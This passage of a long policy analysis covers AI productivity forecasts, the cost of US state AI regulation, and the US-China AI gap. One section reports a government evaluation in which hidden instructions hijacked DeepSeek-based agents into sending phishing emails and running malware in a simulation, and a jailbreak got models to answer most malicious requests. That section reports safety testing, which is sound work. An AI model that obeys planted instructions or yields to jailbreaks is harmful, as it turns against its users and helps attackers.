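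0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

Acemoglu estimated a productivity gain of about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. He thought even this was probably too high because the experiments had tested tasks that are easy to learn and check, and he expected smaller savings on harder ones, such as diagnosing a patient with unusual symptoms.

The calculation multiplies the share of tasks AI can help with by the labour it saves on each, and the result is very sensitive to both inputs. In the IMF staff paper *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026) found studies in which AI could help with 23% to 80% of tasks. Studies of individual tasks found productivity gains of 15% to 55%, equivalent to cutting the labour needed by about 13% to 35%. Multiplying the low figures gives an overall labour saving of 3%, and multiplying the high figures gives 28%.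 All the inputs come from published research, but neither result is a forecast, because both assume that every firm uses AI wherever it can and that labour is the only cost. Bellon and colleagues report that estimates of the productivity gain over a decade run from below 1% to 35%.

### Why the estimates differ

In 2023 Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani published one of the most optimistic early estimates, projecting that generative AI could raise American labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. They assumed that AI could take over roughly a quarter of current work and that most displaced workers would find other jobs. Their ten-year period begins only once about half of firms have adopted the technology, whereas Acemoglu's begins immediately.

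British ministers adopted the OECD paper *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, by Francesco Filippucci and colleagues. Filippucci's team used the same kind of task-based calculation as Acemoglu, applied it sector by sector, and varied how fast firms adopt AI and how much its capabilities expand. Those two assumptions explain most of the width of their range for Britain, 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. The OECD projects relatively large gains for Britain because it has large finance and technology sectors.

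| Estimate | What it measures | Points a year | Assumptions that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | US total factor productivity | Under 0.07 | AI is worth using on only 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Bellon and colleagues, 2026 | UK total factor productivity | 0.1 to 0.5 | Share of work exposed to AI; savings from replacing relatively costly labour |
| OECD, 2025 | UK labour productivity | 0.4 to 1.3 | Speed of adoption; future capability |
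| IMF, 2024 | UK productivity, apparently output in two scenarios | 0.9 to 1.5 | Heavy investment; in the higher scenario, a general rise in productivity |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | US labour productivity | About 1.5 | AI does a quarter of current work; the clock starts after wide adoption |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure, shown in the second column. Labour productivity includes the effect of giving workers more equipment and total factor productivity does not, so the same forecast produces a bigger number for labour productivity. The IMF's top estimate for Britain fell from 1.5 points a year in 2024 to 0.5 in 2026 mainly because the later figure uses total factor productivity, and IMF economists had hardly changed their minds. Tavares's forecast of an almost 4% rise in total factor productivity is about 0.4 points a year over a decade, which is within the 2026 range.

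Even after that correction, Tavares's higher scenario has about six times Acemoglu's gain in total factor productivity. Acemoglu may be too pessimistic, mainly because AI has kept improving while several of the experiments behind these estimates date from 2023. Bellon and colleagues add that AI could speed up innovation, an effect that the simple calculation leaves out. The main reason the other estimates may be too optimistic is that a tool that saves time in an experiment may save much less in an office, where the work then waits for someone else.

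American officials cited none of these studies in Trump's January order, Vance's Paris speech or the July plan, nor any work on growth from the Council of Economic Advisers, the president's economic staff. The British figures were selective and badly converted, but they could be checked, while American officials gave no growth estimate for their claim that AI would bring prosperity.

### What measured productivity shows

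According to the IMF, Britain's labour productivity grew by about 2% a year before the 2008 financial crisis and about 0.5% afterwards. IMF staff expected growth to recover to about 1% a year. An extra 1.5 percentage points would raise it to about 2.5%, faster than before the crisis.

Nothing like that had happened by the end of 2025. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge University, reports that productivity rose by 4.3% between 2019 and the last quarter of 2025, on a measure that uses payroll tax records to count workers. The rise is 3.8% without imputed rent, which statisticians add to GDP for people who own their homes. These figures amount to about 0.6% to 0.7% a year.

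These figures are a poor test of the forecasts. Most of the period came before many firms used AI, and Tavares, Acemoglu and the OECD all made projections for a decade. The data are also weak. The alternative to payroll records is the Labour Force Survey, whose response rate fell to 12.7% in 2023, so low that the Office for National Statistics stopped publishing results from it for several months. A gain of 0.07 points a year would be too small to detect in such data, but a gain of 1.5 points would be much harder to miss, because over two years it would come to about 3%, most of what Britain achieved in the previous six years.

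Ministers had one measurement from actual use, a June 2025 estimate that AI tools were saving civil servants 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a working day. In September a member of the Lords replied that "time savings, however welcome, do not equate to productivity", according to Westminster Brief's *Civil Service*, and asked how the government would measure the real gains. In March 2026 a parliamentary committee was still asking how officials had calculated the "curiously specific" 26 minutes. Its letter, the House of Commons' *AI efficiencies* (2026), suggests that civil servants had probably reported the savings themselves, and that the average might not represent what others would save.

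Even if the 26-minute figure is accurate, it is only the third input in the sum above, the saving for people who use the tool. The saved time would raise output only if the civil servants spent it on something useful.

### What a growth projection can say about catastrophe

All the projections in the table are for an economy in which AI works more or less as intended. None includes a chance of catastrophe, so, like the £400 billion estimate in Clifford's plan, they show only what a country might gain.

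The projections do help answer the narrower question of what waiting would cost. If Britain achieved all of Tavares's higher path one year late, it would lose between £46 billion and £53 billion of output each year for a decade, or about £500 billion in all. The figure of £47 billion a year is therefore about right as the yearly cost of a one-year delay, though it is wrong as the average benefit of AI. If AI added only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points a year, the bottom and top of the 2026 range, the same delay would cost roughly £3 billion to £15 billion a year.

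This is an upper limit on what a safety rule could cost through delay, because it assumes that nobody in Britain could use any AI for a year. A rule requiring developers to test new frontier models before release would delay only the newest systems, and firms could keep using the ones they had. The delay would still have a cost, which officials could reasonably cite against such a rule.

Economists can include bad events in their models. Bellon and colleagues simulated Britain losing access to foreign AI models, found that even a moderate disruption could cause large losses, and concluded that domestic AI was valuable as insurance. The IMF's 2024 review also lists "misuse of AI technologies" beside cyberattacks as a possible cause of financial and economic instability in Britain. IMF staff gave the combined risk a medium probability, which they defined as 10% to 30%, and a high impact. They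 described these ratings as subjective, and economic instability is a much smaller harm than mass casualties. But ministers left this warning about AI out of the press release in which they quoted the IMF on growth.

### Models that include catastrophe

A few economists have directly weighed growth against the risk of human extinction. The best known is Charles Jones of Stanford University, who wrote *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his main example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, with a 1% chance each year that it kills everyone. Society decides how many years to run the AI before stopping it and keeping the gains.

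One more year is worth the risk as long as

g / δ > v

where g is the extra growth, δ (delta) is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value people put on a year of life, divided by what they consume in a year. Jones took v to be about 6 for Americans, based on how much people will pay to avoid small risks of death. In his example g / δ is 10, so society should start.

v rises as people get richer, because life becomes more enjoyable while another holiday or a bigger house adds less. How fast it rises depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. If each doubling of income is always worth the same to them, v goes up by 0.1 a year and takes 40 years to reach 10. By then people would consume about 55 times as much as at the start, but there is a one in three chance that they would not have survived. If people tire of consumption somewhat faster, in line with a common alternative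 assumption, society should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a risk of about 4%. A modest change in an assumption about human preferences therefore greatly shortens the time for which society should accept the risk, even with growth and danger held constant.

The same rule also works for the ministers' number, although Jones did not apply it there. With g at 1.5 points and v at 6, the benefit justifies a yearly extinction risk of up to 0.25%. With g at 0.5, the top of the 2026 IMF range, the limit is about 0.08%. Some people who work on AI think the danger is far below these levels, and others think it is far above them. Jones's formula cannot settle this disagreement, but it shows why a government needs estimates of both g and δ, the yearly extinction risk. The ministers had an estimate of g but did not look for one of δ.

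Jones's results also give a reason to develop AI faster. If AI cured diseases and halved the ordinary death rate, people should accept a much higher risk of extinction, because they would be trading one risk of death for another. GDP largely omits medical benefits like these, so output projections may leave out the strongest case for AI.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones started from the value American regulators typically place on preventing one death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. After allowing for the possibility that safety spending achieves nothing, Jones found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified under a wide range of assumptions, even if nobody cared about future generations. For Britain, 1% would be about £31 billion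 a year.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models how fast to adopt a new technology that might turn out to be disastrous, when some of the damage could be irreversible and society learns about the danger over time. The best policy in the model is to adopt slowly at first and speed up if no disaster occurs. If the potential damage grows along with the technology's benefits, a more productive technology calls for slower adoption, so a higher growth forecast is a reason for more caution.

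Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner reached a conclusion more favourable to growth in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They argued that humanity may have to pass through a dangerous stage of technology, and that moving faster shortens it. Richer societies also have more reason to give up some consumption for safety, so risk could rise for a while and then fall. An opportunity-first government could have used this argument because it concerns how a policy affects the probability of disaster. The argument holds only if governments spend their new wealth on safety and speed does not itself add too much risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledged that sufficiently bad policy could reverse their result.

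## Estimates of what regulation costs

American officials argued in 2025 that regulation would reduce the growth expected from AI. They made this argument most directly when they tried to stop the states from regulating AI. Congress had passed no general AI law, so most binding rules were likely to come from the states. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, set out the argument in May. Republicans in Congress then tried to suspend state AI laws for ten years, and when that failed, Trump signed an executive order against them in December.

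### Cruz's hearing

Cruz chaired a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May, officially recorded in *Winning the AI Race* (2025). The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. All four companies sell AI or the equipment for it, and no independent economist testified.

In his opening statement Cruz warned that state legislators, inspired by Biden, were threatening firms with "heavy compliance costs", but he gave no figure. His evidence was the American internet boom of the 1990s and Europe's slower growth.

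According to Cruz, Washington regulated the early internet lightly. Congress deregulated through the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and in 1998 it passed what he called a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes so that state laws would not "balkanize" online trade. By 2000, productivity and investment had grown very strongly for five years.

The details give his argument less support. The 1998 moratorium initially ran for three years, and Congress kept renewing it, but it covered only taxes on internet access and taxes that singled out online trade. States could still enforce their fraud and consumer protection laws. Congress passed a children's online privacy law in the same month. The 1996 act also required local telephone companies to open their networks to competitors, which is fairly heavy regulation.

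The boom coincided with rapidly falling computer prices and a stock market bubble that burst in 2000. Even if regulation had been as light as Cruz described, one country's experience in one decade could not separate the effect of regulation from these other causes. The comparison also assumes that AI is about as dangerous as the early internet, which is the point in dispute.

### The gap with Europe

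Cruz told the committee that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. He blamed the gap on heavy European regulation, but he also attributed virtually all of it to technology and shale, and shale oil and gas production has little to do with internet policy.

The 50% figure is about right in dollars at market exchange rates, but exchange rates account for part of it. On that measure, the EU economy was still slightly larger than the American one in 2008, when the euro was strong. Population growth accounts for another part, because the US population has grown by about 30% since 1993 and that of today's EU by well under 10%. A gap in output per person remains, and technology companies explain much of it, so Cruz was right to point to them. But the EU's main data protection law took effect only in 2018 and its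 AI Act entered into force in 2024, too late to explain why Europe produced no Google or Amazon.

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), the legal scholar Anu Bradford attributed the gap mainly to causes other than regulation: a market divided by language and national law, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, and less success in attracting skilled immigrants. She did not measure how much each contributed, so her argument weakens Cruz's but does not prove that regulation was harmless.

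Cruz's best-sourced number was that EU firms receive only 6% of global funding for AI start-ups, a tenth of the American share. He credited a European Commission report, almost certainly *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024) by the former central banker Mario Draghi. Cruz said the report "directly blames" the EU's regulatory approach. Draghi did criticise the AI Act and the burden of digital rules, but he also blamed scarce venture capital, weak links between universities and business, and differences between national rules. That last criticism supports Cruz's case for a single American standard, but not for having no standard at all.

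Business groups and a free-market think tank repeated the argument without adding data or estimating the cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Sen. Cruz for Light Touch Approach to AI Regulation* (2025) endorsed the internet comparison on the day of the hearing. Two months earlier, Richards (2025), a Chamber policy director, wrote that regulation was largely responsible for Europe's lack of competitiveness. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* made the same claim.

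### A thousand bills

Republicans put the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the summer 2025 budget bill, and its supporters' favourite statistic was that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills. That was accurate, as trackers counted between 1,033 and 1,136 for 2025, depending on their definitions. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, later used 1,200, according to *Patchwork or Consensus*, a memo disputing his conclusion from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank.

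Most of these bills had little to do with AI companies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, judged in *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”* that about 40% were not really about AI, and that about 90% of the rest put no specific requirement on developers. That leaves around 60 bills in every thousand. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) used a broader test and counted 210 bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI. It classed 2.9% of these, or six or seven bills, as concerning frontier and foundation models.

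| Bills in 2025 | Number | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced, on anything related to AI | 1,136 | MultiState, cited by the Institute for Family Studies |
| Enacted | 136 | The same |
| Enacted, and directly regulating AI companies | 26 | The same |
| Introduced, on frontier or foundation models | 6 or 7 | Gluck and colleagues, converted from a percentage |
| Signed, on catastrophic risk from frontier models | 2 | CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* |

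The two signed bills were California's SB 53, in September, and New York's RAISE Act, in December. Neither was law when the Senate debated the moratorium. The measure would therefore not have suspended any existing state law on catastrophic risk, but it would have blocked new ones for a decade.

Dean Ball, who had helped write the American plan while working at the White House, reached a similar conclusion about the count. Although Ball is a long-standing critic of state AI laws, he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?* that the vast majority of the 1,000 bills were "not worthy of concern" and that several dozen were substantively regulatory. He was much more alarmed by laws in Illinois and Nevada restricting AI in mental health care than by the two frontier safety laws.

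The number of bills is still some evidence of cost. Companies pay lawyers to follow bills that never pass, and several dozen regulatory bills are a lot for a small firm to track. The number also keeps rising. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) reports more than 1,500 under consideration in 2026. But the cost of a patchwork depends on how much the laws that pass differ or conflict, which a count of bills doesn't measure. Adler asked critics to name the contradictions between the laws.

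### The Senate vote

The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and Sacks and Kratsios backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strike AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Senate Republicans tied it to federal money for broadband. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter version, but the deal collapsed (Hendrix, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, 2025). Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

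Senators mostly debated consumer protection, not the economic argument, before voting 99-1 to strike the AI moratorium from the budget bill. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat and a sponsor of the amendment with Blackburn, defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, all consumer protections popular in both parties. Her statement does not mention catastrophic risk, and she had told the May hearing that she too wanted America to move fast and beat China.

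### The December order

In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December, Trump made three objections to state AI laws. He argued that differing rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, that some laws force bias into models, and that some regulate beyond state borders. Only the first objection concerns cost, and he cited no estimate, study or bill count to support it. The only state law he gave as an example was Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination.

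Colorado's law was a reasonable example for an argument about cost. Ball called the state's attempt to implement it a nightmare, and its Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had publicly supported the moratorium. But the law covers unfair decisions on matters such as jobs and loans, so trouble with it is little evidence of what it costs to test whether a model could help someone with biological weapons.

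In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House repeated the figure of 1,000 bills and promised that lower compliance costs would "enhance innovation", again without quantifying the claim. The fact sheet quotes Trump's warning that without one federal standard China "will easily catch us".

An earlier draft of the order went further. The text in *Rumored Trump EO*, which leaked in November, describes California's new law as based on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose significant catastrophic risk. *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, published by IAPP, a trade body for privacy professionals, confirms that the draft criticised the California law and adds that it also objected to "fear-based regulatory capture". Someone in the administration had now disputed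 the danger itself, though the draft asserts this without addressing Bengio's report, by then ten months old. The version Trump signed omitted the sentence about "speculative suspicion".

The final order does not mention catastrophic risk. It directed the administration's advisers to draft a federal law overriding conflicting state laws, with exceptions for child safety, data centre infrastructure, states' own use of AI and any other topics the advisers chose to add. Trump also asked the Commerce Department to list state laws that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. California's frontier law was an obvious candidate for the list because it consists largely of disclosure duties.

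### What Europe's data law did to investment

These officials did not cite the best available evidence on the cost of regulation. Much of it comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted how organisations collect and use personal data since May 2018.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, a 2018 working paper by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared venture capital deals for young technology firms in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect. It found that weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average deal shrank by 39.6%. The comparison assumes that the two markets would otherwise have moved together, but American venture funding was booming that year. It also covers only the first months, when investors were least sure what the law required.

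*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, covers 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users, so the apps that were never released are probably the larger loss. A later study by Mert Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud provider. Two years after the law took effect, European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable American firms, as if the law had raised the cost of data by about 20%.

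These effects are large, and they support Cruz's general claim that digital regulation can reduce investment. However, none of the three studies estimates the value of the privacy that people gained.

How far these cost estimates apply to AI safety rules depends on who has to comply. The GDPR covers nearly every business that handles Europeans' data, including a single programmer with an app. Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente estimated in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* that it cut the profits of exposed companies by 8% on average, with the heaviest losses among small technology firms and no clear effect on the largest.

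### Who paid for the cost estimates

The most quoted figure for AI regulation comes from the Center for Data Innovation, which estimated in 2021 that the EU's AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. The centre belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that takes money from technology companies.

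It built on a study by the Centre for European Policy Studies, paid for by the European Commission, which had drafted the act. That study put compliance at up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. The Centre replied that its figure applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of the total, and only to firms starting with no safeguards. Each estimate had a sponsor with an interest in the result, but readers could check the assumptions, and the dispute was about one of them. Cruz and the White House offered nothing that readers could check in this way.

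Neither figure covers frontier models. One of the few published estimates that does is *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?* (2025), by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Rinehart asked several chatbots to estimate the staff time needed to comply with an early version of New York's bill. Their estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, roughly the work of one full-time employee. At an assumed $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to about $560,000. That version of the bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The method is crude, and the hours cover only compliance work, so extra safety tests or a lawsuit would add to the cost.

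### Rules for a few large developers

California's law applies most of its duties, chiefly publishing a safety plan and reporting serious incidents, to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. New York adopted the same test. Using public estimates from May 2026, CSIS, a Washington think tank, found only three models above the computing threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number is probably higher because developers seldom publish how much computing they used, but the test excludes almost every start-up. Trump's concern for small firms therefore hardly applies to these laws.

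If compliance took twenty people costing $500,000 a year each, far more than Rinehart's chatbot estimates, it would cost $10 million a year. That would be 2% of revenue for a company at the threshold and much less for a larger one. Neither state requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, so neither directly imposes the cost of delay, which can run to billions of dollars.

Opponents can fairly reply that legislatures can tighten a law after passing it. Ball worried about this, although he considered the risk to start-ups minimal and the danger "believable enough" for governments to take seriously. Illinois has since passed a similar law that adds compulsory outside audits from 2028, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* by Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law.

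Regulatory thresholds can also discourage growth. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied French firms, which face extra labour rules once they have 50 employees, and found that firms just below the threshold innovated less. They estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by about 5%. A company nearing $500 million in revenue has less reason to stay below that threshold, since the duties are light and the rewards of growing are large.

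The cost is also low because the laws ask for little that is new. CSIS found that the bills that passed mostly mirror what leading developers already do, while stricter proposals, such as a mandatory way to shut a model down, failed. Laws that only ask companies to continue their existing practice do little to lower the probability of a disaster. They would mainly affect developers that lag behind or might otherwise drop their safeguards. There may be several of these. In a 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm.

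## Comparisons of American and Chinese AI

In December 2025 Trump warned that China would soon catch up in AI unless the United States adopted a single federal standard. How likely that was depended partly on the size of America's lead, and his officials disagreed widely about it.

### What officials claimed

David Sacks gave the best-known estimate at an Amazon conference in Washington on 10 June 2025. He said that China was "maybe" three to six months behind, not years, and that excessive regulation could damage American innovation (Alper, 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*). The White House later explained that he meant AI models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to Reuters reporting cited in TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*.

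Sacks had used the same range in January, just after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model. He reasoned in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* that R1 was about as capable as OpenAI's o1, which had come out some four months earlier. This is a reasonable method, but he applied it to only one pair of models. The four-month gap is measured from the preview of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024. The full version came out in December, less than seven weeks before R1.

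Two days after Sacks spoke in Washington, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House hearing that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025. He expected most or all of them to stay in China. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that he warned against "a false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him attributing the figure to "our assessment", so outsiders could not check it.

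The Action Plan calls America the global leader in data centre construction, hardware performance and models, but gives no figures. In September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that American AI "dominates" and that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". Trump told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that America was leading China "by a lot". PolitiFact contrasted this claim with Sacks's estimate and experts' view that China was only months behind. Of these officials, only Lutnick cited a published test.

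### How to measure the gap

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The site uses these votes to score each model. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the best American model scored 9.26% higher than the best Chinese one in January 2024 but only 1.70% higher in February 2025.

Those percentages are hard to interpret because the scale has no meaningful zero. It is easier to convert a lead of d points into the share of votes the stronger model should win:

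share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Top scores in early 2025 were around 1,350, so a 1.7% lead was about 23 points. With that lead, the American model would win about 53% of votes against the Chinese model, down from about 65% a year earlier. Ordinary users could barely tell the two apart by 2025, but most were not asking for the kind of help with software, science or weapons that matters most for severe risk.

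Stanford also compared scores on benchmarks. At the end of 2023, the best American model led the best Chinese model by 17.5 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and by 31.6 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A year later, the leads were 0.3 and 3.7 points. Part of this change reflects real progress by Chinese developers, but scores on easy tests also bunch near the top, so models with similar scores may still differ widely on harder tasks.

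Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index and measures how long Chinese models take to match American ones. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. Sacks's range covers the low end of these results.

The delay is sensitive to small differences in score. Alibaba's Qwen3 model of July 2025 scored 145.3 on Epoch's index, about level with OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 144.9 and was released a little over three months earlier. But OpenAI released o3 on the same day as o4-mini, and o3 scored 146.8. More than seven months later, the DeepSeek and Moonshot models of November and December scored about 145, still below o3. Epoch's margins of error for most of these models are around two to four points either way, more than the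 gap between o3 and o4-mini.

Comparisons based on release dates can also understate the American lead because they leave out models that American companies have built but not yet released. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, but did not release o3 until April 2025.

The final comparison is the number of chips. Kessler's figure for Huawei's output in 2025 was about the number of Nvidia chips that xAI, an American developer, had in its Memphis data centre that year. But annual output differs from the stock of chips a country can use. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that Huawei already held more than two million Ascend processor dies made by the Taiwanese firm TSMC. Huawei's newer chips use two dies each, so the stockpile could have supplied about a million chips, if Huawei could assemble them and obtain the memory.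 Kessler's figure also leaves out Nvidia chips that Chinese firms had bought, smuggled or rented abroad.

Chinese chips are closing the gap with Western ones in technical specifications, according to Epoch AI, but their software is unstable and badly documented, so Chinese developers still prefer Western chips for training. Differences in spending add to the American advantage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

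### The American government's test of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published the evidence behind Lutnick's remark. It tested three DeepSeek models against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, using 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The results are in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. One American model also cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance, although DeepSeek was known partly for being cheap.

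The differences in security were larger. AI agents carry out tasks for a user, such as handling email, and an attacker can hijack one by hiding instructions in something it reads. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to obey such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. With the jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

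Lutnick's description "far behind" is more accurate for DeepSeek than for Chinese AI as a whole. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 138.5. Alibaba's Qwen3 was less than five points behind GPT-5. It had come out two months before CAISI's evaluation, but CAISI did not include it. DeepSeek was a natural choice to evaluate because it was famous and its downloads had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, but it was not the strongest Chinese developer at the time.

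The evaluation is relevant to catastrophic risk mainly because of the jailbreak result. A model that answers nearly every malicious request is dangerous to the extent that its answers are useful, and V3.1 was the weaker model on cyber tasks. CAISI's main findings don't cover biological or chemical weapons. The censorship result matters for other reasons but is not evidence about mass casualties.

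### Why the measures disagree

| Measure | American lead | When |
|---|---|---|
| Preference votes, Stanford | About 53 votes in 100 | February 2025 |
| MMLU and HumanEval, Stanford | 0.3 and 3.7 points | End of 2024 |
| Release delay, Epoch AI | Seven months on average | 2023 to 2025 |
| Cyber and software tasks, NIST | Over 20% more tasks solved than DeepSeek | September 2025 |
| Chips, the White House | One to two years | June 2025 |

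These results can all be accurate, because they compare different things. SPAR (2026), an AI safety research programme, found that the measured gap between American and Chinese AI varied nearly fivefold depending on the metric. It also found that developers' own published scores were about five percentage points higher than independent ones, but the difference was similar in both countries, so self-reporting probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

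Some also suspect that Chinese developers tune their models more closely to well-known tests than American developers do. The blogger gleech suggests that Chinese models may cope less well with unfamiliar tasks, citing a Yi model from 01.AI that did noticeably worse on new questions. The same question arose in 2026 about Moonshot's Kimi K3. On published benchmarks it looked level with American models released one to seven weeks earlier, but scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, doubted that it had really caught up.

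Developers cannot train on the questions in private tests, but outsiders have to trust whoever runs them. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that Chinese models were about eight months behind American ones. A commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* thought DeepSeek was probably just well tuned for public tests. The commenter added a less charitable reading, that American models had done best on benchmarks only the American government could run.

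Other recent estimates of the gap are shorter. A UK AISI study reported by NDTV found leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind closed frontier models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In a 2026 update, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three in an earlier estimate. Epoch's figure compares open and closed models rather than countries, since some American models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, are open-weight and some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed.

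Independent groups mostly estimate the American lead at four to ten months. Sacks was probably a little pessimistic about the lead in June 2025, and the phrase "by a lot" was misleading for models, though not for chips.

### The race argument

Sacks used America's small lead as an argument against regulation. PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun* reported that he also used it in June 2025 to criticise state AI rules. The argument holds only if America's lead is small, safety measures would slow America down, China would not slow down too, and a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one.

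The premise that America's lead is small is the best supported, at least for models, but officials did not hold to it. If American AI dominated, as Lutnick claimed, the country could spend a few more months on testing without losing its lead. The importance of a small lead also depends on how AI develops. If a developer could use a slightly better model to improve its next one very quickly, a lead of a few months might be decisive. In an August 2025 post, Sacks argued that this was not happening and that leading models were performing at similar levels. If he was right, falling slightly behind would hurt American companies but would hardly be decisive.

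Sacks offered no evidence in June 2025 that safety measures would slow America. The effect depends on the measure. The Californian and New York laws, which mainly require disclosure, would use up very little of a seven-month lead. A licensing system could use up much more, and by June 2026 that had become Sacks's target. He warned in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* that America was "only six to nine months ahead" and that an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI could lose it the race. If approval took six months, his warning would be reasonable for products on sale. But a rule that delays the release of a finished model need not stop its developer from training the next one, so the lead in what companies can build would shrink by less than the delay.

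A tenfold difference in spending on computing power probably has more effect on which country leads in AI than the salaries of a compliance team.

Officials also cited no evidence for the claim that China would not slow down. China already restrains its developers in some ways. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering many chatbots to the public, although the main purpose is to control political content. Xi Jinping has since called for AI always to remain under human control. American sceptics can reply that a speech doesn't bind China, and that a government trying to catch up has little reason to wait. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, and that this made cooperation harder.

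The premise also depends on the two countries competing for the same goals. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) disputes this. American AI depends on private investment and leads in large models and commercial software, while Chinese policy concentrates on self-sufficiency in chips, lower costs, and robots and other physical uses. If that is right, American caution about frontier models might do little to advance China's goals. Chinese developers may also learn partly by training on the output of American models, and to that extent slower American progress would slow China too.

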